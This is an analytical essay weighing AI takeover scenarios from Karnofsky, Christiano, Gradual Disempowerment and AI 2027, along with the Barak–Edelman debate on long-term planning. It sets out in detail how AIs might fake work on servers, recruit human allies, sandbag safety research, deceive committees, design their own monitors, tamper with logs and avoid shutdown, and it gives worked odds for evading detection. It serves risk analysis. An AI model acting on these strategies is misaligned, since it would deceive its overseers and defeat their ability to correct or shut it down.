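OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Three more years of such growth would turn 7 million workers into about 450 million, if each worker still needed the same amount of computing power. Karnofsky also assumes the training machines can run copies once training ends. But OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, and most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. A company could therefore run more copies than the size of its final training run suggests, but only by taking computing power away from experiments or customers.

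Each copy may become more expensive to run, because companies now improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each task. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much computing on each task, the same machines can run only 1 per cent as many copies. That would reduce Karnofsky's 300 million copies to 3 million. The first human-level systems might even cost more than the people they replaced. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* applies this to Karnofsky's essay and finds the scenario much less plausible if copies cost as much to run as OpenAI's o3 model at its highest setting, about $3,000 a task.

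In a comment on that post, the writer Gwern replied that companies would use expensive reasoning largely to produce training examples for the next model, which would learn to reach the same answers cheaply. A model that was 1,000 times too expensive to run might become 100 times too expensive, then 10, and so on. Another commenter noted that extended reasoning seems to help less when there is no reliable way to check the answers. A company can't test a plan for deceiving a government as easily as it can test a program. Cheap, plentiful copies may therefore become available later for strategy than for programming.

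Renting more machines also looks harder than Karnofsky supposed. The world's capacity for running models is growing about 3.4-fold a year while demand grows about tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). However, much of the hardware is outside the leading companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so there is plenty to bid for, and an AI copy that earns more than its machine costs could outbid other users. The growing demand fits Karnofsky's story, in which people make most of the copies because it is profitable.

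The larger gap is in ability. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of a set of freelance projects to a standard a paying client would accept. When the test came out, the best agent had managed 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to the summary in *Our latest work*. Companies can already run millions of copies of a model, but the models still fall short of the ability that Karnofsky's first premise assumes.

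### From rented servers to an "AI headquarters"

In an appendix, Karnofsky describes how the copies might go from working for people to controlling their own territory. People use AIs throughout the economy, and perhaps in military drones and aircraft. The AIs mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, and a few incidents don't persuade the world to stop using them. But most of their servers are in a few places that people could attack or shut down, so the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers and factories.

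In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs get a headquarters by recruiting people through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment after the takeover. The AIs give these allies money and valuable inventions, and the allies buy property in their own names, so the authorities see an ordinary human business. Other AIs break into the servers of the companies that run them and fake evidence of normal work while using the machines for themselves. The AIs at the headquarters then buy more computing power and build robots and weapons until they can attack, with help from AIs elsewhere.

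| Step | Close precedent? | Who reacts? | Second try? | Do people help? | Once people know they are in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming numerous | Yes | Hardly anyone | Hardly needed | Yes, for profit | Owners stop adding copies and shut some down |
| Earning money | Yes | Competitors | Yes | Yes, as customers | Banks freeze accounts |
| Recruiting allies | Yes, in fraud and espionage | Some targets report it | Yes, with other people | Yes | Police pose as volunteers |
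| Faking work on company servers | Partial, in embezzlement | Auditors, security staff | Doubtful | Yes, unknowingly | Owners distrust everything the AIs produce |
| Securing property | Yes | Hardly anyone | Yes | Yes, as buyers and tenants | Investigators trace purchases and electricity use |
| Defending the headquarters | Partial, in small armed states | Governments | Only with spare sites | Perhaps a host government | The conflict is already open |
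| Overpowering armies | No | Governments, armies | Doubtful | Some allies | The conflict is already open |

Until people notice, the AIs can use familiar methods, most of which they can retry with a different bank, landlord or recruit. During this period numbers substitute for strategy, just as a swindler who fails with 99 people and succeeds with one doesn't need much insight into any of them.

Once people know what the AIs are doing, every step becomes harder at the same time, so the AIs can't use one to make up for another. If their accounts are frozen, for example, they can neither pay rent nor recruit. Governments might also do things they have never done, such as switching off data centres in several countries together, and the AIs would have to guess how much of its own economy a government would sacrifice. They would have no past war of this kind to learn from, although criminals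 and spies have left plenty of records.

Karnofsky gives several reasons why the AIs might survive discovery. The authorities may see that the headquarters is gathering resources without grasping how dangerous it is. Its weapons and allies may deter an attack, as those of some small countries do, or the AIs may be hidden at many sites. Keeping governments unsure and deterring them both take strategic skill, because the AIs must predict how governments will react. The AIs need much less skill to refuse to work. If power grids and armies run on AI, switching it off hurts people immediately, however badly the AIs plan, though the AIs have this advantage because people have already given them authority.

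Staying secret until then is harder for a large group. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the essay doubted that AIs belonging to different owners would unite. Karnofsky replied that he was only asking what AIs could do if they were aimed at defeating humanity. The commenter argued that whatever helps AIs trust each other tends to help their overseers too. If the AIs plot by email, an investigator can pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan. Copies of one model might avoid being caught this way by reaching the same decision without exchanging messages. They would still have to act at the same time, and the best time depends on what people are doing.

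Choosing that time would be difficult, because the AIs would have to weigh several dangers with no earlier case to guide them. Another commenter pointed out that if the AIs killed everyone, power stations would fail and the AIs would stop running. They would first need perhaps a million robots to keep a basic economy going, and people might notice the factories. Someone replied that the AIs could run on salvaged parts and existing chips for decades. But if they waited too long, people might build a rival AI that defeated them.

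Karnofsky compares the attack to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless uprisings but join quickly once they see a chance of winning. A sceptical reader responded that slave revolts have historically failed. Haiti, the great exception, suggests that both numbers and strategy matter. Enslaved people there greatly outnumbered their masters, and they had a gifted strategist in Toussaint Louverture, who played France, Spain and Britain off against one another.

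Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of AIs small would not remove the danger. One escaped AI could hack a few servers, recruit some people and rent more machines, and it might look like an investment firm to outsiders. It would have fewer accomplices who could expose it than a large population of AIs would, but it would also have fewer chances to try again after a failure.

### Dividing a new problem into familiar jobs

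Organisations often solve unfamiliar problems by dividing them into jobs that somebody already knows how to do, so the workers need no special talent for the unfamiliar. Nobody had been to the Moon when NASA began planning to send people there, but its welders and programmers did something close to their usual work, and seamstresses from a company known for bras and girdles sewed the spacesuits. Similarly, AIs fighting an unprecedented war might need only to hack, forecast, buy supplies and write orders. This decomposition argument is the best support for the view that enough AIs with ordinary competence would be sufficient for a takeover.

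But someone has to decide how to divide the work. NASA's engineers argued for more than a year over whether to land a whole spacecraft on the Moon or send a small lander down from lunar orbit. NASA chose the lander, and that decision determined which jobs the project required.

NASA also had no enemy trying to stop it from reaching the Moon. In Iraq, by contrast, when American forces fitted vehicles with jammers to block the radio signals that set off roadside bombs, the bombers switched to wires and pressure plates. A crew could then operate its jammer perfectly and still lose the vehicle. The army needed people who could see that jamming no longer solved the problem and divide the work differently.

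Decomposition therefore reduces the number of workers who need skill in unforeseen situations, perhaps to a tiny fraction, but not to zero. A tiny fraction may be enough in a human organisation, because people differ and the organisation can promote its best strategists. Three hundred million copies of one model all have the same planning ability, so either every team has a good planner or none does. If none does, the AIs could hire human strategists. They could also try several divisions of the work and keep whichever succeeded, but this relies on trial and error instead of foresight, so it works only if the AIs survive the failed attempts.

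### How far repeated attempts can replace skill

As with Sable's many options, much depends on whether a failure can end the whole scheme. To take invented figures, suppose that the AIs make 300 attempts at some decisive step, such as seizing a country's weapons, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

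Now suppose that the attempts come one after another, and that each failure has a 10 per cent chance of provoking a response that ends all further attempts. To get another attempt, the AIs must fail without provoking the response, and the chance of that is 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.891. Adding up the chances of succeeding at the first attempt, the second and so on gives

0.01 × (1 + 0.891 + 0.891² + …) ≈ 0.01 ÷ 0.109 ≈ 9 per cent

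The series ends after about nine attempts on average, so the AIs' readiness to make 300 hardly matters, and their skill matters much more. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, the overall chance would rise to 53 per cent. If the AIs instead hid their failures better, so that each failure had only a 1 per cent chance of provoking the response, the overall chance would rise to 50 per cent.

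Copies of one model are also likely to share weaknesses, so their attempts probably aren't independent. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the model has a flaw that makes every attempt fail, such as a habit that makes its messages easy to identify. The 95 per cent then falls to 57 and the 9 per cent to about 6, and no number of extra attempts can raise either above 60. A defender who finds the flaw in one copy can exploit it in all the others, as amateurs have done by repeatedly beating Go programs with the same unusual play.

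Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when two models from different laboratories failed the same task, they shared at least one identical error 71 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 30 per cent. The tasks involved applying company policies, which is very different from fighting a war, but copies of a single model should have even more errors in common.

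The AIs could protect themselves against shared failures by training a variety of models, and one of Karnofsky's readers thought anyone building an AI army would want variety. But varied models might have different goals and be harder to unite. Copies alike enough to make Karnofsky's second premise believable would probably also fail together.

If the AIs make all 300 attempts at once, a response to the first failure comes too late to stop the rest. The chance of at least one success goes back up to 95 per cent, or 57 per cent allowing for the possible shared flaw. However, the AIs can't learn from their failures between attempts. Nearly 300 failed attacks would also alert everybody, so one success would have to be enough to win outright.

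They would also have to prepare all 300 in secret. If defenders have an independent 1 per cent chance of discovering each preparation, the chance that they discover none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so large numbers help the defenders as well as the attackers.

### A thousand plans at once

Participants in a discussion on the LessWrong forum considered whether even weak AIs could manage so many plans. One compared them to chess programs, which seem to switch plans constantly while human players stick to one or two lines of attack. Human armies need a simple strategy that everyone can follow, such as a landing in northern France. An AI has far more working memory, so its strategy might consist of a thousand simultaneous plans. Another participant imagined a very capable AI with a separate plan for each country. Within a country, it might secretly advise every candidate for the leadership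 of some group, to gain influence whoever won.

The participant who proposed the thousand plans also relayed an objection that they thought was good. The proposal assumes that planning takes AI agents little effort, but agents built on language models are particularly weak at planning even over the medium term and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first AIs able to threaten humanity might therefore plan less than people would, and less well. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues made a similar point about unexpected obstacles, although later that year OpenAI's agents got past several obstacles without human direction.

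The objection seems right for weak AIs. A chess program can see the whole board and judge each position separately, whereas a thousand plans carried out in the world interfere with each other. Two copies might blackmail the same minister, or one copy's clumsy theft might lead the police to another's warehouse. Preventing this interference is itself a planning problem that grows with the number of plans.

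Poor planning also means that fewer attempts succeed and more failures give the AIs away. In another invented example, a thousand independent attempts with a 0.1 per cent chance each have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success if they all happen at once. If they happen one after another, with the same 10 per cent risk that each failure exposes the AIs and ends the attempts, the chance is about 1 per cent.

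## Stories in which people hand over control first

A badly planned takeover fails when people discover it and respond. They are less able to respond if they have already handed control of their armies, police and factories to AI systems. An AI with that control wouldn't have to steal computers, money or weapons, because people would have given it all three for ordinary reasons.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), described a world in which people hand over control to AI systems in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought failure would probably be a slow loss of control, possibly followed by a sudden one, rather than a surprise attack by one powerful machine.

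### Institutions that pursue what they can measure

Trial and error works well on goals that somebody can measure quickly. A campaign can test a thousand messages to find the ones that persuade people to vote for Alice, but it can't use this method to help a voter work out whether Alice would build the society he wants. Christiano similarly says that reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and that increasing wealth on paper is easier than increasing real control over resources.

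Christiano expects AI to widen the gap. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might at first deal with their causes, but eventually hides its failures and suppresses the complaints. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world. For a time people notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the fixes become too complicated for people to reason about, so they leave those to trial and error too, using another measurable target. Christiano doubts there will be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

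No AI in this part of the story needs a plan for taking over. The systems become skilled at manipulating people through repetition, and a failed message does them little harm. Reformers do face opposition that adapts to them, because millions of systems keep finding out what works. A government could defeat this opposition by banning the systems outright, which would stop them from learning by trial and error. Christiano answers that a state that seriously restricted AI would fall behind economically and militarily. Competition between states is thus much of what keeps governments from stopping the AIs, a role that Sable's cunning plays in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

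The second part of the essay adds AI systems that seek influence. Training tries out a vast number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system would try to score well because that is how it would gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. If it did so often, giving more power to systems that seemed trustworthy would just make seeming trustworthy the best way to gain power, so influence-seeking systems would earn money for their owners and offer sensible advice.

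The break comes once society could no longer recover if its automated systems failed together. Until then, an influence-seeking system does best by behaving well, because people can replace it if it misbehaves. After that point, it has more to gain from securing its position in the aftermath of a collapse. Christiano expects a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack to set off the first failures, which then spread from system to system. He also describes a bloodless version, in which generals give an order, find that it isn't carried out, and have the same problem when they try to respond.

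Many systems in this cascade fail because conditions no longer resemble their training, so poor performance in unfamiliar situations helps to bring about the catastrophe. A controller that misreads a crisis and shuts down a power grid may do as much damage as one that exploits the crisis. But some of the influence-seekers must still cope well enough to hold on to power afterwards. They must also judge when people can no longer recover, because people will probably shut down any that move too soon.

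Force may matter more here than the essay's wording suggests. A commenter pointed out that by this stage any effective army would consist of robots, so people could not overcome AI systems that turned against them. People would have built those armies themselves.

### Economies, cultures and states that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human control without influence-seekers. They argue that institutions serve people because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society that doesn't need human work.

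In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Companies produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, people lose those wages and companies sell to whoever still has money. A company that keeps humans making its decisions loses to faster rivals. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only as automation nears completion, so workers might see no reason to object until late.

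Culture has had its own safeguard, because a belief that destroys the community holding it tends to disappear too. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such a belief going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern spreading through machines. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

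Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to answer to them less. A government that taxed AI companies and policed the streets with machines would need its citizens even less. Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem from one to the other. If the state gives everybody an income from AI profits, for example, people come to rely on the state for money when it no longer needs their taxes or labor.

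No AI has to plan the handover, and each may do exactly what its owner asks. A manager automates a department to save money, and a defence minister automates a brigade because a rival country has done so. These steps have precedents, people take them willingly, and they can try again if an attempt fails. Unions, voters and regulators may resist, but their opponents are mostly other people with money or security at stake, who supply whatever strategy is needed to overcome that resistance.

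The case rests on incentives and historical comparison, and some of the history counts against it. Norway, for instance, has remained a democracy through half a century of oil wealth, perhaps because its institutions were strong before it found oil. It is also harder to show that people would lose influence permanently than that they would lose it at all, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't count a reversible loss as disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A depression or a revolt halfway through might leave people with enough power to reverse course.

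### Takeover that nobody seeks

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, without a single defining event. It can still be a takeover, because takeover depends on who ends up in control, not on what anyone intended. If AI systems run the courts, police and factories, decide how to run them, and can't be removed, they have taken over, even if each system got its role through an ordinary purchase.

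If every AI still obeys its owner, but competition forces all the owners to give much the same orders, humanity loses its influence without AI gaining control. This is disempowerment without a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues allow for both outcomes. If a takeover by purchase is workable, it refutes the strict claim that every takeover requires competence in unforeseen strategic situations. Disempowerment through competition would not refute that claim, however bad the result.

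People might refuse to give AI command of a company or an army until it could deal with rivals and surprises, in which case a takeover by this route would still require that skill. But people often delegate to systems that work well in ordinary conditions and badly in unusual ones. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, and financial firms kept trading by computer. Generals may be more cautious than traders, though perhaps not if they fear that an enemy will act faster.

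### How the AI gains power in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI systems scheme for power, but people hand over most of what the systems need. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in a race with a Chinese one, DeepCent. It has two endings, and in the "race" ending everyone dies.

By autumn 2027 an AI called Agent-4 does much of OpenBrain's research and runs its cybersecurity. It has acquired goals its makers didn't intend, and it gets caught. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when noise is added to its workings, as though it had been spending effort on doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest it often thinks about deception and takeover. A whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders demand a pause. But DeepCent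 is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees reassuring evidence but no alarming evidence, and the committee gives it more freedom. Cabinet officials, members of Congress and military leaders soon spend hours a day talking to it. Agent-5 could attempt a coup at this point but holds back, because people could probably still switch it off.

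In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both governments create special zones where AI plans the factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace agreement under which a new system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. It is supposed to serve both countries but secretly serves the AIs that designed it. Governments let it expand until mid-2030, when it releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

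| Step | Close precedent? | Who reacts? | Second try? | Do people help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in use after discovery | Partial, in corporate scandals | Safety staff, press, Congress | Doubtful | Yes, by voting to continue |
| Building a successor with hidden aims | No | Safety staff, weaker AI monitors | Doubtful | Yes, unknowingly |
| Winning officials' trust | Yes, in lobbying | A few critics | Yes | Yes |
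| Getting factories and weapons | Yes, in arms races | The rival country, by doing the same | Yes | Yes, eagerly |
| Making a secret deal with the rival AI | Partial, in cartels | Inspectors from both countries | Doubtful | Yes, unknowingly |
| Killing everyone | No | Few people still can | No | No |

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of keeping control. The takeover is therefore complete more than two years before the killing starts. They add that the plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as skilled at politics and strategy as a typical corporate lobbyist.

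That remark summarizes the argument that delegated power replaces strategic skill. An AI doesn't need to hack ministers' computers if they already trust its advice, or defeat an army it already commands. Each new grant of authority gives the AI another tool and often removes an opponent.

The argument fits the middle of the story best. A typical lobbyist can usually improvise when a new scandal breaks, so the comparison with lobbyists doesn't show that an AI could manage without that ability. Building Agent-5 and making the secret deal also take more than lobbying. Earlier delegation helps even there, because OpenBrain relies on AI monitors, and Agent-5 largely designed the monitoring system meant to watch it. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same chess comparison as Yudkowsky and Soares, so their plot is one guess among many.

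### Keeping people's trust

If an AI behaves well because it has no other aims, it can keep people's trust simply by doing its job, and auditors will have nothing to find. Most of the AI systems in *Gradual Disempowerment* could be of this kind. An AI with hidden aims can behave in much the same way while it waits, though it has something to conceal. Developers also test models repeatedly and train away the faults they find, so passing inspections may be one of the skills an AI has practised most.

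People have kept up deceptions for years by familiar means. Bernard Madoff ran a huge investment fraud in New York while a competitor sent detailed warnings to the regulator, journalists questioned his results and government examiners visited his offices. He was not an exceptional strategist, but he kept his clients' trust with steady returns and a good reputation. The fraud collapsed in 2008, when the financial crisis led clients to ask for more money than he had.

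Examiners could not look inside Madoff's head, but researchers can probe an AI's internal activity. They can also run thousands of copies of it through invented situations and change their methods without telling it. Hiding from them for years is therefore a partly novel contest against opponents who adapt. Agent-4 fails to stay hidden but survives anyway.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that investigators have a 20 per cent chance each quarter of finding good evidence that an AI has hidden aims. If people shut the AI down as soon as they find such evidence, it has about a 7 per cent chance of lasting three years. If they act on the evidence only half the time, its chance rises to 28 per cent, the same increase it could have gained by hiding its aims better.

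The length of the contest also depends on how quickly people give up control. In *AI 2027*, only a few months pass between the discovery of Agent-4's aims and the point of no return. If handing over control took 20 years, an AI would have to keep its aims hidden through 20 years of improving inspections.

### What the authors have revised

Events have moved more slowly than the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In February 2026 they estimated that progress was at roughly two-thirds of the expected pace and moved its likely arrival to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

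*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) raises their earlier estimate of the pace to 70 to 90 per cent. At a pace of 75 per cent, the "automated coder" would arrive in mid-2027. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Halstead is more cautious and gives it a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030.

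Two missed predictions bear on the handover. The Chinese government does not seem to have merged the country's AI projects, as it does by mid-2026 in the scenario. The survey the team chose to track public attention to AI also showed no increase, although they think AI has become much more prominent. The first miss weakens the pressure behind the 6–4 vote, which depended on a close Chinese rival, but American rivals could supply the same pressure. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an alternative scenario from the same organisation, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only a month behind.

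### Would people notice and defend themselves?

Slower progress also gives people longer to prepare. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes the main objection of this kind in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that in the scenario, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

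Buterin estimates that better air quality could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and simple improvements to people's immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18. A measles patient infects perhaps 15 others where nobody is immune, so with these measures each patient would infect fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak would die out. He also expects software to become much safer as developers use AI to find flaws before release, and he wants people to have their own AI assistants that warn them of manipulation.

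He doesn't claim that people would win easily, and he accepts that a full-scale biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous. But an AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if the attack probably wouldn't fully succeed. His defences work only if the leading AI doesn't control all the local authorities in charge of physical security, can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and doesn't dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

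By 2030 in the race ending, Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media, and its robots dominate industry. The strongest American and Chinese AIs have joined forces, so they could supply faulty air filters and vaccines to people who ask them for protection. Buterin writes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so his objection is strongest before the handover is complete. If cities run their own security and officials consult several independent AIs, an AI seeking control has to deceive other AIs as well as people, which takes more strategic skill than lobbying.

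People may notice the danger and still not stop the handover. In *AI 2027*, the press, Congress and foreign governments all notice it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and so replace more people. A company or country that holds back alone falls behind those that don't. Once essential services run on AI, as in Karnofsky's scenario, even an agreed halt could be very disruptive.

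Rivals don't always give in to competitive pressure. In 1987, rival countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, although industry could find substitutes more easily than it could for AI. The *AI 2027* team itself thinks an agreement on AI is plausible enough to aim for. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In December 2026, however, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, observed in *AI #197* (2026) that many people who oppose handing the future to AI also expect very strong pressure to do it, and that opposing a handover is not a plan for preventing one.

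## Two rival firms: the objection that long-term planning gives AI little advantage

The pressure on people to hand over control depends partly on how much better an AI would use it. If a company run by an AI had little advantage over a rival with a human boss and AI staff, owners could keep a person in charge without going bankrupt. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman imagine a contest between two such firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI.

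Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at programming, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build an AI that can plan over years. But they doubt this AI would have much of an advantage over people with powerful AI tools.

### Why a hostile planner might not be enough

The argument depends on a distinction between short-term and long-term goals. An AI with a short-term goal produces something that people can judge on its own, such as a bridge design, a program that meets a specification or a win at chess. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, requires a strategy that people can't confidently assess until they have carried it out. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal even though the bridge may stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone starts building.

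According to Barak and Edelman, humanity loses control only if two hypotheses are both true:

1. Somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals.
2. In several key fields, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country or company that uses only short-term AI will be at a severe disadvantage.

The argument includes the second hypothesis because a hostile planner would have to defeat the people of its own time, who would be using short-term AI to secure their networks and design their weapons. If that AI is as good at hacking and engineering as anything the planner has, the planner's only advantage is in planning, the skill Bostrom called strategizing.

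Chess is an awkward precedent, which they mention in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could consistently beat programs playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, appeared, presumably because the person had nothing left to contribute. A human chief executive might become unnecessary in the same way, unless business is much harder to predict than chess.

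### How far ahead anyone can see

Barak and Edelman think extra skill at processing information is worth less the further ahead a plan reaches. For example, a detailed computer model predicts the next few days' weather much better than a rule of thumb does. Its errors grow further ahead, until it does no better than the average for the time of year, which anyone can look up. They expect economies and politics to become harder to predict in the same way, because so many people are reacting to one another.

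The returns to more accurate measurement can fall quickly. If forecast errors double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 20 days, since a thousandfold is about ten doublings. Another 20 days requires a further thousandfold improvement.

In the firm with a human CEO, an AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The CEO could follow the reasoning and then check whether market share rose. To outperform this firm, the AI-run firm would need strategies that nobody could explain so briefly, like a queen sacrifice that works only because the chess program has an answer to every reply. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would follow one blindly.

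They also cite the average scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched with the men's later careers:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a firm with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Head of a firm with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Head of a firm with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
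| Member of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640 |

The heads of large firms score lower than doctors in cognitive ability but earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

This is weak evidence. If leadership depended equally on 16 unrelated talents, and boards picked the best person in every thousand, their choices would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean overall, but only 3.4 ÷ √16, or 0.85, on any one talent. The Swedish figures are therefore compatible with leadership being a rare ability that the test mostly doesn't measure. Scores also rise with firm size. Edelman later agreed that this might be the essay's weakest point. The evidence would still have some weight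 if AI excelled only at what the test measures, but an AI that had studied the records of thousands of companies might pick up some of the other talents.

A further argument concerns training. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and receives a reward when they work. If the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has a probability q of leading to a dead end, the chance of ever reaching the reward is

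(1 − q)ᴴ

If each step of a plan independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the whole plan has a 37 per cent chance of succeeding over 100 steps but only a 0.004 per cent chance over 1,000. A chess program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, but the AI chief executive in Ngo's example cannot. Barak and Edelman therefore expected developers to train powerful AI on short tasks, and saw no reason for such training to regularly produce long-term goals. An AI programmer rewarded for each task separately gains nothing in training by failing one task to make later ones easier.

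### Chaos, growth and being one step ahead

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, replied in a comment that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Many chaotic systems stay within fixed limits, as the temperature in Paris does. In these systems, the probability of each state eventually stops depending on where the system began, so knowing the starting point no longer helps to predict it. But wealth and technology have kept growing and are still far from any physical limit. Kosoy concluded that this leaves ample room for an AI to plan better than people over long periods.

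Barak answered that the future consists of a predictable trend and noise. In his view, a fairly simple rule captures the trend, and complicated rules tend to be more sensitive to the noise, so simple rules do best in the long run. Kosoy disagreed, arguing that the world contains processes that run at many speeds, and that a planner can start from the slow ones and work backwards to what it should do today.

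Because of growth, early choices can have large effects much later, but it doesn't follow that making those choices well takes more insight than a person with good advisers has. Anyone patient can reinvest profits, and people would start with nearly all the capital. An AI might reinvest faster and waste less, but its advantage would then come from carrying out a familiar plan efficiently.

Another commenter pointed out that a planner often needs to be only one step ahead of its rival. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel. German forecasters expected the bad weather to last, and Field Marshal Rommel went home for his wife's birthday. Twenty extra days of foresight would be very valuable to a general, even if they seem a small gain from a thousandfold improvement in measurement.

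Such an edge is harder to keep when both sides have similar tools. Barak expected attackers and defenders to keep competing in hacking, with both using AI to find flaws. Kosoy doubted that people could always tell their AI clearly enough what to prevent. Barak thought this was easy for hacking, since people already catalogue and score security flaws. Kosoy answered that a proof that software is secure is only as good as its assumptions about the hardware, and asked how anyone would verify that defences against a biological attack were foolproof.

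### Christiano's reply: short-term skills can be enough

Paul Christiano, who had described institutions slipping out of human control three years earlier, agreed with much of the essay. He thought AI's advantage would probably lie in short, well-defined decisions, and he shared some of the scepticism about an AI outwitting humanity through complex strategy. He also thought deliberately building narrow systems could postpone the danger significantly, though not indefinitely. He estimated the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, depending on what one counts.

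Christiano disagreed mainly over the second hypothesis. Barak and Edelman had considered whether companies would build AI with long-term goals because it planned better. Christiano described two ways such goals could arise even in an AI that planned no better than a person.

His first example is an AI that writes software for a business. The company can judge the code by reading it and asking the AI for its reasons. Or it can run the code and reward the AI according to what happens in the next hour, such as how much computing the code uses and what users say. Running the code is very informative, so companies that refuse to reward results may fall behind. But rewarding results also encourages the AI to fake them, as with the police force in his earlier essay. The AI might alter logs or mislead users, neither of which requires a long-term plan.

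Suppose the company discovers the tampering a month later and trains the AI to stop. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people would discover within a month. In the second case, training has given it a reason to care about the next month instead of the next hour. If the company later discovers a subtler trick after a year and trains the AI not to use it, the AI may learn to look a year ahead. Eventually, the only failures left may be those that people can't catch and correct.

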